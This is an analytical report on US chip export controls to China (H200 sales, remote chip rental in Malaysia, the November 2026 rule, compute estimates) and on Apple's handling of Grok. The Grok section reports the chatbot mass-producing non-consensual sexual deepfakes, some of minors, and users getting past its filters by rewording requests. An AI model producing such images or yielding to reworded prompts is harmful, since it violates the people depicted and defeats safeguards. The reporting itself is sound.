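ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story from August. Their American licenses apparently allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China because it had little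 confidence in further approvals, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, adds that several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 each, and that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

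These deliveries add up to tens of thousands of chips. The $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter suggests a somewhat higher number, 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, though some of those may never have left Hong Kong. By either estimate, Chinese companies had received at most about a tenth of what Washington would have let them buy, if all ten had allowances of 100,000 chips. At the same assumed price, the stockpile would be worth at least $15 billion, several times Nvidia's reported sales, and the public figures don't explain the difference.

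Chinese companies looked for other ways to get chips. By the end of October, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The H20 had been a similar way around the rules, but on a much smaller scale than this order would be if Nvidia fills it.

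On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's limits had made the business unreliable, but Nvidia also had problems in the United States. Huang had resigned on November 12 over relationships that included one with a former executive of Megaspeed, as Martin reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (2026). Lawmakers were asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in connection with chip smuggling. BIS had also tightened its rules on overseas data centers the day before Nvidia's announcement. Huang was back as chief executive by December 3, but there was no sign that shipments had resumed.

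### Dependence on American chips

One argument for selling the chips is that it keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. Engineers write AI programs for particular chips, and most already know Nvidia's programming tools, so a company that trains its models on Nvidia's chips has a reason to buy them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would otherwise set the standard in other countries too. Each sale to a Chinese customer also deprives Huawei of revenue it could have spent on developing a better chip.

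Huang made the argument more cautiously in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He wrote that America benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. On this view, a strict ban would slow China for a few years and then leave it with a supply chain that Washington could not influence.

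Beijing's limits suggest that Chinese officials believe this argument and are therefore trying to limit China's dependence. They let companies buy H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and try to reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. China then gets the chips it most needs without becoming as dependent as Lutnick hoped. High prices in the unofficial market show that Chinese companies would buy many more if they could, so the policy might work if the companies alone decided.

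### A control with a price

Critics worried more about the deal's consequences than about the H20 itself. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that putting a price on security concerns would show China and America's allies that US principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, also warned against setting a precedent. In her opening statement at the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use America's AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

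The critics' prediction held up well at first. Trump named a price for a weakened Blackwell at the same press conference where he explained the H20 deal, and he offered the H200 four months later. Once a government has sold one exception, a company can reasonably treat a refusal on the next chip as negotiable. The government also takes a quarter of the price, which gives it a reason to want more sales. Sastry and colleagues preferred a regulator to a cloud company because of this conflict of interest, but here the regulator is part of the government that collects the fee.

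But $600 million is a trivial sum for the US government, and the money probably didn't drive the decision. Rare earths mattered far more to Washington in 2025. The critics' case therefore extends beyond the fees, because a president who will trade chip controls for minerals may trade them for anything else China can withhold. Forecasters trying to predict which chip Washington will license next should follow the trade talks at least as closely as the technical thresholds.

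The concessions stopped at the H200. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, predicted in August 2025 that the backlash over the H20 would discourage any further weakening of the controls. That looked wrong in December, when Trump approved H200 sales to China, but a year later Washington had still not licensed Blackwell's main data center chips for China, and Congress was preparing to forbid such licenses.

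### What Congress may take out of the president's hands

In an earlier dispute in Congress, in 2025, Nvidia got lawmakers to drop the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, from the annual defense bill, with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026. In July lawmakers moved three measures into the next defense bill over Beijing's objections, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed to go into the package.

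- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

House Republicans have since published the text of the defense bill. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from December 9, reports that it would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license for the most advanced chips to companies based in China and other countries of concern. It would also cap shipments of the chips it covers to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS can remove a similar cap in the January rule by issuing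 another rule, but only Congress could remove the bill's cap if it became law.

In Tsebelis's terms, the bill would add veto players to a decision that the president can now make almost alone. The 30-day window for other licenses is probably the weakest part. If it works like the existing procedure for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution that the president could veto, so blocking a sale the president wanted would take two-thirds of both chambers. The ban on Blackwell is much firmer, since no official could waive it in return for a fee or a shipment of rare earths. But it is guaranteed for only 18 months, so Congress could let it expire in mid-2028, while Trump is still in office.

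## Chinese companies renting US chips in other countries

Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, but some rented them in other countries. A company such as ByteDance could open an account with a cloud provider in Malaysia that had bought the chips legally, and train its models there. Forecasts that counted only the chips inside China left out this computing power. By one estimate, it was equivalent to about a million H100s, more than Chinese companies had from any other single source. Since November 19, 2026, a provider has needed a US license to rent computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

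### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to things that cross a border. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, it uploads its code and data, trains the model for some weeks, and downloads the result. The chips stay in Malaysia, so the only export is the original shipment to the cloud provider that bought them.

BIS had already accepted this reasoning. In January 2009 it advised that US export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center could therefore let customers use chips remotely even if shipping them the same chips would have required a license.

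Smuggling is a separate matter, because anyone who ships a restricted chip to China without a license is breaking US law.

### ByteDance and Aolani

In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance was planning with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. By BIS's measure, those chips would have roughly as much computing power as 82,000 H100s. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a longer investigation that the newspaper published in November, which described ByteDance as the main customer for about $2.5 billion of Aolani's hardware in Malaysia.

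Under this arrangement, ByteDance can use the chips but does not own them. Because Aolani is the buyer, the sale did not need the license that ByteDance would have needed to buy the same chips for its own data center.

Aolani is one of several such providers. ByteDance reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, another data center company, and Alibaba plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, south of Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion of data center investment, mostly from American and Chinese companies. People in the industry told the *Journal* that Malaysia could become the world's second-largest data center hub, after Virginia, in large part because of Chinese customers.

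The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, and that more of this work had moved there since the US blocked sales of the H20 chip to China that April. If the report was right, blocking a weak chip encouraged some Chinese developers to use much stronger ones abroad.

Nvidia set its own limits, asking cloud providers outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share of their business that ranged from 30% to 49%, and to remove Chinese managers and investors. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a version from that November that required providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, so a provider could still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

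Nvidia had a financial reason for making its own limit loose. It reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months through July 2026, about 7% of its total. Culper Research, a short seller that gains if Nvidia's share price falls, estimated that more than 20% of the previous fiscal year's revenue depended on Chinese demand, counting customers in other countries. Even if the true figure was well below that, a strict limit would have cost Nvidia a lot of money.

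### What Washington did from 2023 to 2026

US officials knew about the problem and first dealt with a simpler version of it, in which Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, now needed a license to buy the chips, but it could still rent them from a company that wasn't Chinese.

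Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips, period." The following month her department proposed the know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies, but never finished it. The rule would have required reports on some Chinese customers, but it would not have applied to a Malaysian provider with no American parent.

The Biden administration made its broadest attempt in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought freely. Most other countries, including Malaysia, would have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although providers with special approval could have imported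 more. The rule would have limited how many chips were available to rent, but it didn't ban renting them to Chinese companies. Aolani's 36,000 B200s alone would have exceeded Malaysia's basic allowance by more than half.

In May 2025, after protests from the industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. According to Parekh, a former Biden official thinks this decision helped Chinese AI more than any direct sale of chips to China, because Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand then imported about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. Many of those chips must serve customers with no connection to China, so the figure indicates how much Chinese companies could have rented rather than how much they used.

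In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of a chip. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, had argued that existing law gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. After BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, data centers could still rent chips to Chinese customers for another five and a half months.

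The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally issued a rule on November 16, four days after Huang resigned from Nvidia and on the day that Trump left for a meeting with Xi. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

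The week before, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to a Singapore cloud company with Chinese customers. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. By November, two other parts of the government had taken over writing the rule from BIS, the licensing office, and they wanted a stricter one. A forecaster who had studied only BIS would have missed this change.

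### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule has two main license requirements, one based on the customers a data center serves and the other on the country it is in.

Under the first, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center anywhere outside the United States will use them to supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The owner of a data center also needs a license to start serving such customers after importing the chips for another purpose. Suppliers have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

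BIS partly kept its 2009 position, so cloud computing in general still falls outside the export rules. The new license requirement applies to the chips and depends on what the exporter or owner knows about their use, so BIS does not have to treat the rental itself as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a firmer legal basis by covering remote access directly.

The second requirement covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government thinks carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

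A company can be exempt from one requirement and still need a license under the other. Oracle, for example, hosts a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. As an American company, it can bring in more chips under the reporting exemption. But if Oracle knows that the chips will give ByteDance more computing power than the threshold allows, it still needs a license.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt from the customer-based requirement. This matters a great deal to ByteDance, the largest Chinese renter, because recommendations are central to its business. The exemption could also be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model and the provider earns money by accepting the customer's description of the work.

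The Commerce Department can impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. This threat gives Malaysia a reason to enforce an American rule against companies that have brought it a lot of investment.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A "significant" volume means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Reaching the threshold therefore takes about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

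| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers with eight chips each |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 | Between four and five racks with 72 chips each |
| Nvidia B300 | About 60,000 | About 200 | About three racks with 72 chips each |

This is a low threshold by the standards of large AI companies. If 760 H100s were busy 40% of the time, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. The 36,000 B200s in the Aolani plan would exceed the new threshold by a factor of more than 100.

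Even so, a developer can do useful work below it. DeepSeek disclosed that training DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 760 chips could do the same run in about five months. DeepSeek may have left out some of the computing it used, and a company competing at the frontier in 2026 would want to use far more computing and finish sooner.

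Companies could otherwise avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites, so the government adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Two sites with 400 H100s each would be under the threshold separately, but if linked they would have a combined TPP of 12.7 million and need a license.

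Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Some companies will probably find a legal way to keep each group of computers small. Small groups could work for inference, since copies of a trained model can answer questions at many sites independently. They work badly for training, because the chips training one model have to exchange data constantly.

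### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

Providers already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That threat will work best on a provider that wants to grow. Aolani presumably hopes to buy Nvidia's next chips, and it would lose that chance if it ignored the deadline. A provider that already has the hardware it needs, and no business in the United States, has less to lose. But even that provider needs spare parts and software support, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

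The rule lets officials end the renting but doesn't require them to, because BIS will review license applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of denial.

The government also made claims about whether earlier deals were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". In their defense, the providers can point out that they had spent billions of dollars based on BIS's own advice about cloud computing. But BIS now describes the 2023 rule as requiring a license for chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China, so officials could argue that a provider that built a data center for a single Chinese customer had always needed a license.

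Parekh, who is sympathetic to Nvidia, argues that a loophole two administrations chose to leave open is "a policy choice, not a crime". This argument is persuasive for ordinary renting, which the government could have stopped at any time by writing a rule, but weaker if a provider existed only to buy chips for one Chinese company that could not buy them itself. The legal question matters because a provider that fears prosecution over an old contract may drop its Chinese customers even if it could get a license for them.

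### How much computing power China has

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much compute China has, and the government may not know either. The best public estimates are the two in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

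The first estimate adds up the supply from each source. It converts chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their 8-bit operations per second, which undervalues chips such as the H20 that are best at running trained models.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
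| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Rented chips make up 36% of the total. By comparison, Anthropic alone probably had access to over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Aqib Zakaria's figure for rented chips is among the least certain. He listed known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, added data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and gave each a range of possible sizes based on tender documents and press reports. He also included a multiplier for undiscovered projects. He then drew random values from those ranges 200,000 times and recorded the totals. This is a reasonable way to combine uncertain guesses, but the result depends heavily on the multiplier. Zakaria asked the four biggest American cloud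 providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

His 90% confidence range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures. For the true total to fall near either end, all four sources would have to be unusually small or all unusually large. If the errors are independent, the 90% range should be narrower than the one he published.

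Nick Corvino's estimate, the second one titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, starts from demand. Corvino estimated that running China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other AI would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. He assumed that chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, so the work needs about 431,000. He then added 128,000 for training, which gives a minimum of about 558,000. He also assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because many are in transit, waiting for installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

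Corvino and Zakaria did not compare results until both had finished, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino's total is five times his minimum only because of the 20% assumption. With 10% he would have got 5.6 million, and with 30%, 1.9 million. He based the 10–30% range on conversations and other people's suggestions. His calculation also allows for idle chips twice, in the 55% and in the 20%, and the two allowances may overlap.

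A Chinese official's speech provides another rough check. It put China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). An H100 does about one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, the total was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria's estimate implies for chips inside China.

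Both estimates predate the H200 shipments of summer 2026, which added perhaps tens of thousands of chips. A forecaster should probably assume that Chinese companies could use 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, with a quarter to a half of them abroad.

The distance between China and the rented chips seems to matter little for training. A reader made this point in response to Zakaria, who doubted that the chips were much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending signals to and from China. The chips in a cluster need fast connections with one another, but the developer only has to send in data and collect results. The reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models in Southeast Asia also suggest that the delay is manageable. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

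### What Chinese developers expect to lose

*The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips. This is one company's expectation about the worst case, and licenses or small deployments could reduce the delay. Moonshot may also depend more on renting than ByteDance or Alibaba do, because it is a start-up without their data centers.

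Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

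The firm thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running finished models overseas. That would fit the threshold, since inference is easier than training to divide among small sites. Moving training back would also make the H200s waiting in Hong Kong more valuable. In early November there were 600,000 of them, with more than half the computing power that Zakaria thought Chinese companies were renting abroad. The American rule leaves Chinese developers with fewer other places to train, which puts pressure on Beijing to relax its own limits on H200 imports.

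Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. This requires no export license because the chips never leave the country. But American officials could easily inspect or disconnect the site, which should make it unattractive for a developer's most important work.

### How far renting undermined the controls

For three years after the 2023 headquarters rule, the export controls failed in their goal of keeping China's best developers from training on America's best chips. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies got more computing power from renting than from all the foreign chips they had bought legally or smuggled. They could use Blackwell chips abroad while officials in Washington argued over whether to allow the much weaker H20. A Chinese developer that loses its account in Malaysia next February will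 still have every model it trained there.

However, renting was a worse deal than owning. A provider's price has to cover its chips, its building and its profit, so a company that could have bought the same chips freely would usually have paid less over their lifetime. (Renting may still have been cheaper than buying on the unofficial market inside China.) More importantly, the renters depended on hardware that the United States could still influence. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, and the United States cannot take those back with a new rule. But the companies that hold the chips in Johor need Nvidia's next generation, and Malaysia wants more chips too, so a single US rule could disrupt the rental business within weeks. Egan and Heim identified this advantage of cloud access for the United States in 2023.

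A forecaster in 2023 who assumed that Chinese developers would have no access to top American chips through 2026 underestimated their access by about a million H100s. Projecting that million forward to 2028 may overestimate it by just as much. Chinese companies can't keep much of this capacity by splitting it up, since they would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centers to keep each one below the threshold. If officials enforce the rule, most of the capacity for large training runs will probably disappear, while some of the capacity for inference and recommendations will remain.

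Washington took between a year and a year and a half to restrict each of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. The gap that let Chinese companies rent US chips abroad stayed open at least twice as long. Renting earned money for Nvidia, American server makers and cloud companies, and governments in Southeast Asia, so they all had reason to want it to continue. An administration that knew about the practice and left it alone had in effect agreed to it.

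The US government could agree to these rentals again, this time formally. BIS can license a provider to keep serving a Chinese customer, and Trump has already traded access to the H20 and H200 for money and a calmer relationship with China. The rule is interim, open for comment until January 19, 2027, and the government can loosen it without a vote in Congress. If Aolani gets a license to keep renting B200s to ByteDance, forecasters should add those chips back to their estimates of what Chinese developers can use.

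## Apple's app store rules and Grok

Export licenses and data centers affect who can train an AI model, while app stores affect who can easily use one. Apple and Google run the stores from which most people install phone apps, and both ban apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot that xAI trains in its Memphis data centers, broke these rules on a huge scale, but neither store removed it. A forecaster who expected the stores to act as regulators and quickly remove such a product would have been wrong. Apple privately threatened to remove Grok and rejected two versions of the app before accepting a stricter one. Three months later, Grok could still produce sexualized images of real women.

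### What the rules prohibited

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and, more broadly, content that is offensive, upsetting or "just plain creepy". This leaves Apple a lot of discretion, and the company quotes a Supreme Court justice ("I'll know it when I see it") to explain where it draws the line.

Apps that carry users' content must also filter objectionable material, respond to reports and be able to block abusive users. Apple may remove such an app without notice if people use it "primarily" for pornography or for the "objectification of real people". The word "primarily" gave Grok a possible defense, since most people presumably use it for other things.

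Google's rules were more specific than Apple's. Its *Inappropriate Content* policy bans sexual deepfakes made without consent and apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Under a separate policy on AI-generated content, developers are responsible for what their AI apps produce, so xAI could not simply have blamed its users.

A store can enforce such rules by rejecting an update or removing the app, and Apple's leverage over Grok came mainly from the threat of removal. Rejecting an update is a weak sanction for a chatbot because the old version stays available in the meantime. Grok also makes its images on xAI's servers, so the company can loosen or tighten many of its filters without sending Apple anything to review.

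### January 2026

Early that month, X users found that Grok would readily undress people in photos, including minors. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, cites an estimate of 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. Musk responded to the news with a laughing emoji.

On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*. The next day, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk fixed the problem.

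Apple and Google defend their control over phone apps partly by arguing that a curated store is safer than letting people install whatever they like. In their letter, the senators warned that doing nothing would undermine this claim "in public and in court", according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. They also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps that let people report immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

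X and Grok stayed in both app stores, and neither Apple nor Google explained why. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes the resulting suspicion that the two companies are lenient with apps from rich companies with many users. Critics had made the same complaint about Meta's apps.

### Apple's letter

Apple had been negotiating with xAI, as it explained to the senators in a letter dated January 30. The letter became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a copy. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes it at length.

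1. Apple found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines and told their developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation.
2. xAI submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. xAI submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected Grok again, and warned that it could remove the app.
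4. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved Grok because it had "substantially improved".

Apple probably intended the difference between "resolved" and "improved." It told the senators that Grok was much better than before, but not that it now followed the rules.

In April, NBC News reported that over the previous month it had documented dozens of sexualized images that Grok had made of people without their consent. There were far fewer than in January, but some users could still get the chatbot to put women in towels, sports bras or bunny costumes. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* adds that some had apparently just reworded their requests. Without disputing Apple's account, X replied that it "strictly prohibits" such use and listed its safeguards, including prompt filters and real-time analysis of attempts to evade them.

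It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to Apple. MacRumors says Apple instigated the changes that xAI announced in January, which probably overstates Apple's role. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* lists those changes as a restriction to paying users, limits on editing pictures of real people, and blocks on image generation in certain countries. Apple's rules are much the same everywhere, so the country blocks look like a response to governments. California's attorney general had also opened an investigation into xAI. Apple had a reason to emphasize what it had done, because it was writing to senators who had accused it of inaction.

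Even so, the threat seems to have changed Grok. In less than a month, Apple rejected two versions that xAI had been willing to release and accepted a stricter one. That would have been a quick result for a regulator, though a regulator would normally have had to publish it.

Apple and xAI renegotiated the constraint without changing the written rule. They settled privately how much compliance was enough, and the women in the pictures had no say. If NBC News had not obtained the letter, outsiders would have seen only that Apple had a rule and that Grok was still in the app store, and they could easily have concluded that the rule had no effect.

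### Why Apple was unlikely to remove Grok

Removing the Grok app would have closed only one of the routes to its image tools.

| Route to Grok's image tools | Would removing the Grok app from the App Store have closed it? |
|---|---|
| New download from the App Store | Yes |
| Grok app already on a phone | Usually not, though it would get no more updates |
| The X app | Only if Apple removed X too |
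| Grok's website | No |
| Another app marketplace, in the EU or Japan | Probably not |

In its guidelines, Apple recommends the web to developers who don't like its rules: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." An iPhone user can open Grok in the Safari browser, and Apple doesn't review websites. If Apple had removed Grok from the App Store, xAI would still have gained fewer new users, because many people look for chatbots only there.

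Removing the Grok app alone would have left much of the problem in place, because Grok is also built into X, where people posted the images. Removing X as well would have cut off new downloads of a major social network over one feature. By accepting X's revised version first, Apple avoided having to decide whether to do that.

xAI was also likely to sue. In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store, which he called an "unequivocal antitrust violation", as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, reported. Apple denied it, and users pointed out that other competitors of ChatGPT, such as DeepSeek, had reached the top of the store's rankings. But Apple had built ChatGPT into Siri, its voice assistant, under a 2024 deal with OpenAI, so the accusation was not absurd. xAI sued both companies later that month.

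If Apple had removed Grok five months later, xAI could have told the court that Apple was using its safety rules to protect a business partner. Apple would have had a strong answer, given what Grok was producing, but would have had to defend the removal during an antitrust lawsuit. No public evidence shows that the suit influenced Apple's decision. Still, the suit is a good reason to expect caution, and a cautious company would choose a private warning with several chances to comply.

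Money may also have influenced Apple, which takes a commission of up to 30% on subscriptions bought through an app. When X limited image generation to paying users, it gave people a new reason to subscribe, and Apple would have earned a commission from those who did so on an iPhone. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that the two stores had made $3.9 billion from "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Sherman works for a group that campaigns against the stores. The figure also seems to include revenue from Grok, whose subscribers pay for many other things, so it is a poor measure of what the stores earn from deepfakes. For a company of Apple's size, the lawsuit and the disruption to X were probably more important than the commission.

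### Smaller apps

Apple has been blunter with less prominent apps. In August 2026 it removed Kromix, an image editor that could make sexualized deepfakes of real people, according to dpa-AFX's *Apple Removes Kromix AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Mendes (2026), in *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*, reports that Meta had been running ads for the app, including one with a woman who resembled a prominent American politician. Apple had removed several others in July after it faced legal action over claims that it had let them stay, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026).

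A large user base doesn't always protect an app from removal. In November Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed chatbot with 11 million monthly users, from its store worldwide. Reports had alleged that its characters sent sexual messages to children, according to Sorace (2026), *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*. Apple may have warned Talkie's developer privately first, as it did xAI. But unlike with Grok, Apple did not also have to decide what to do about a social network.

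Apple is much less reliable at finding such apps by itself. In January, the Tech Transparency Project found 47 nudify apps in the App Store. In April, it searched Apple's and Google's stores for words like "nudify" and "undress" and still found dozens, Android Authority reported. The stores were also running ads for similar apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). The quick removals mostly came after a journalist, a watchdog group or a public official named a particular app.

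Apple has said that in one year it rejected more than 150,000 apps with safety problems and closed 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals don't show how many nudify apps get through. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published an April 1 letter asking Apple how many such apps it had found through its own checks, how many user reports it had received, and how many employees worked on the problem. The answers would be more useful to a forecaster than the text of the rules.

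Apple rewrote its App Store rules on October 16. The rule on user content now specifically covers intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. A new rule, 2.5.19, covers "bait-and-switch" apps, which hide a nudify feature from Apple's reviewers and turn it on after approval. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), developers who do this can lose their Apple developer accounts as well as the app.

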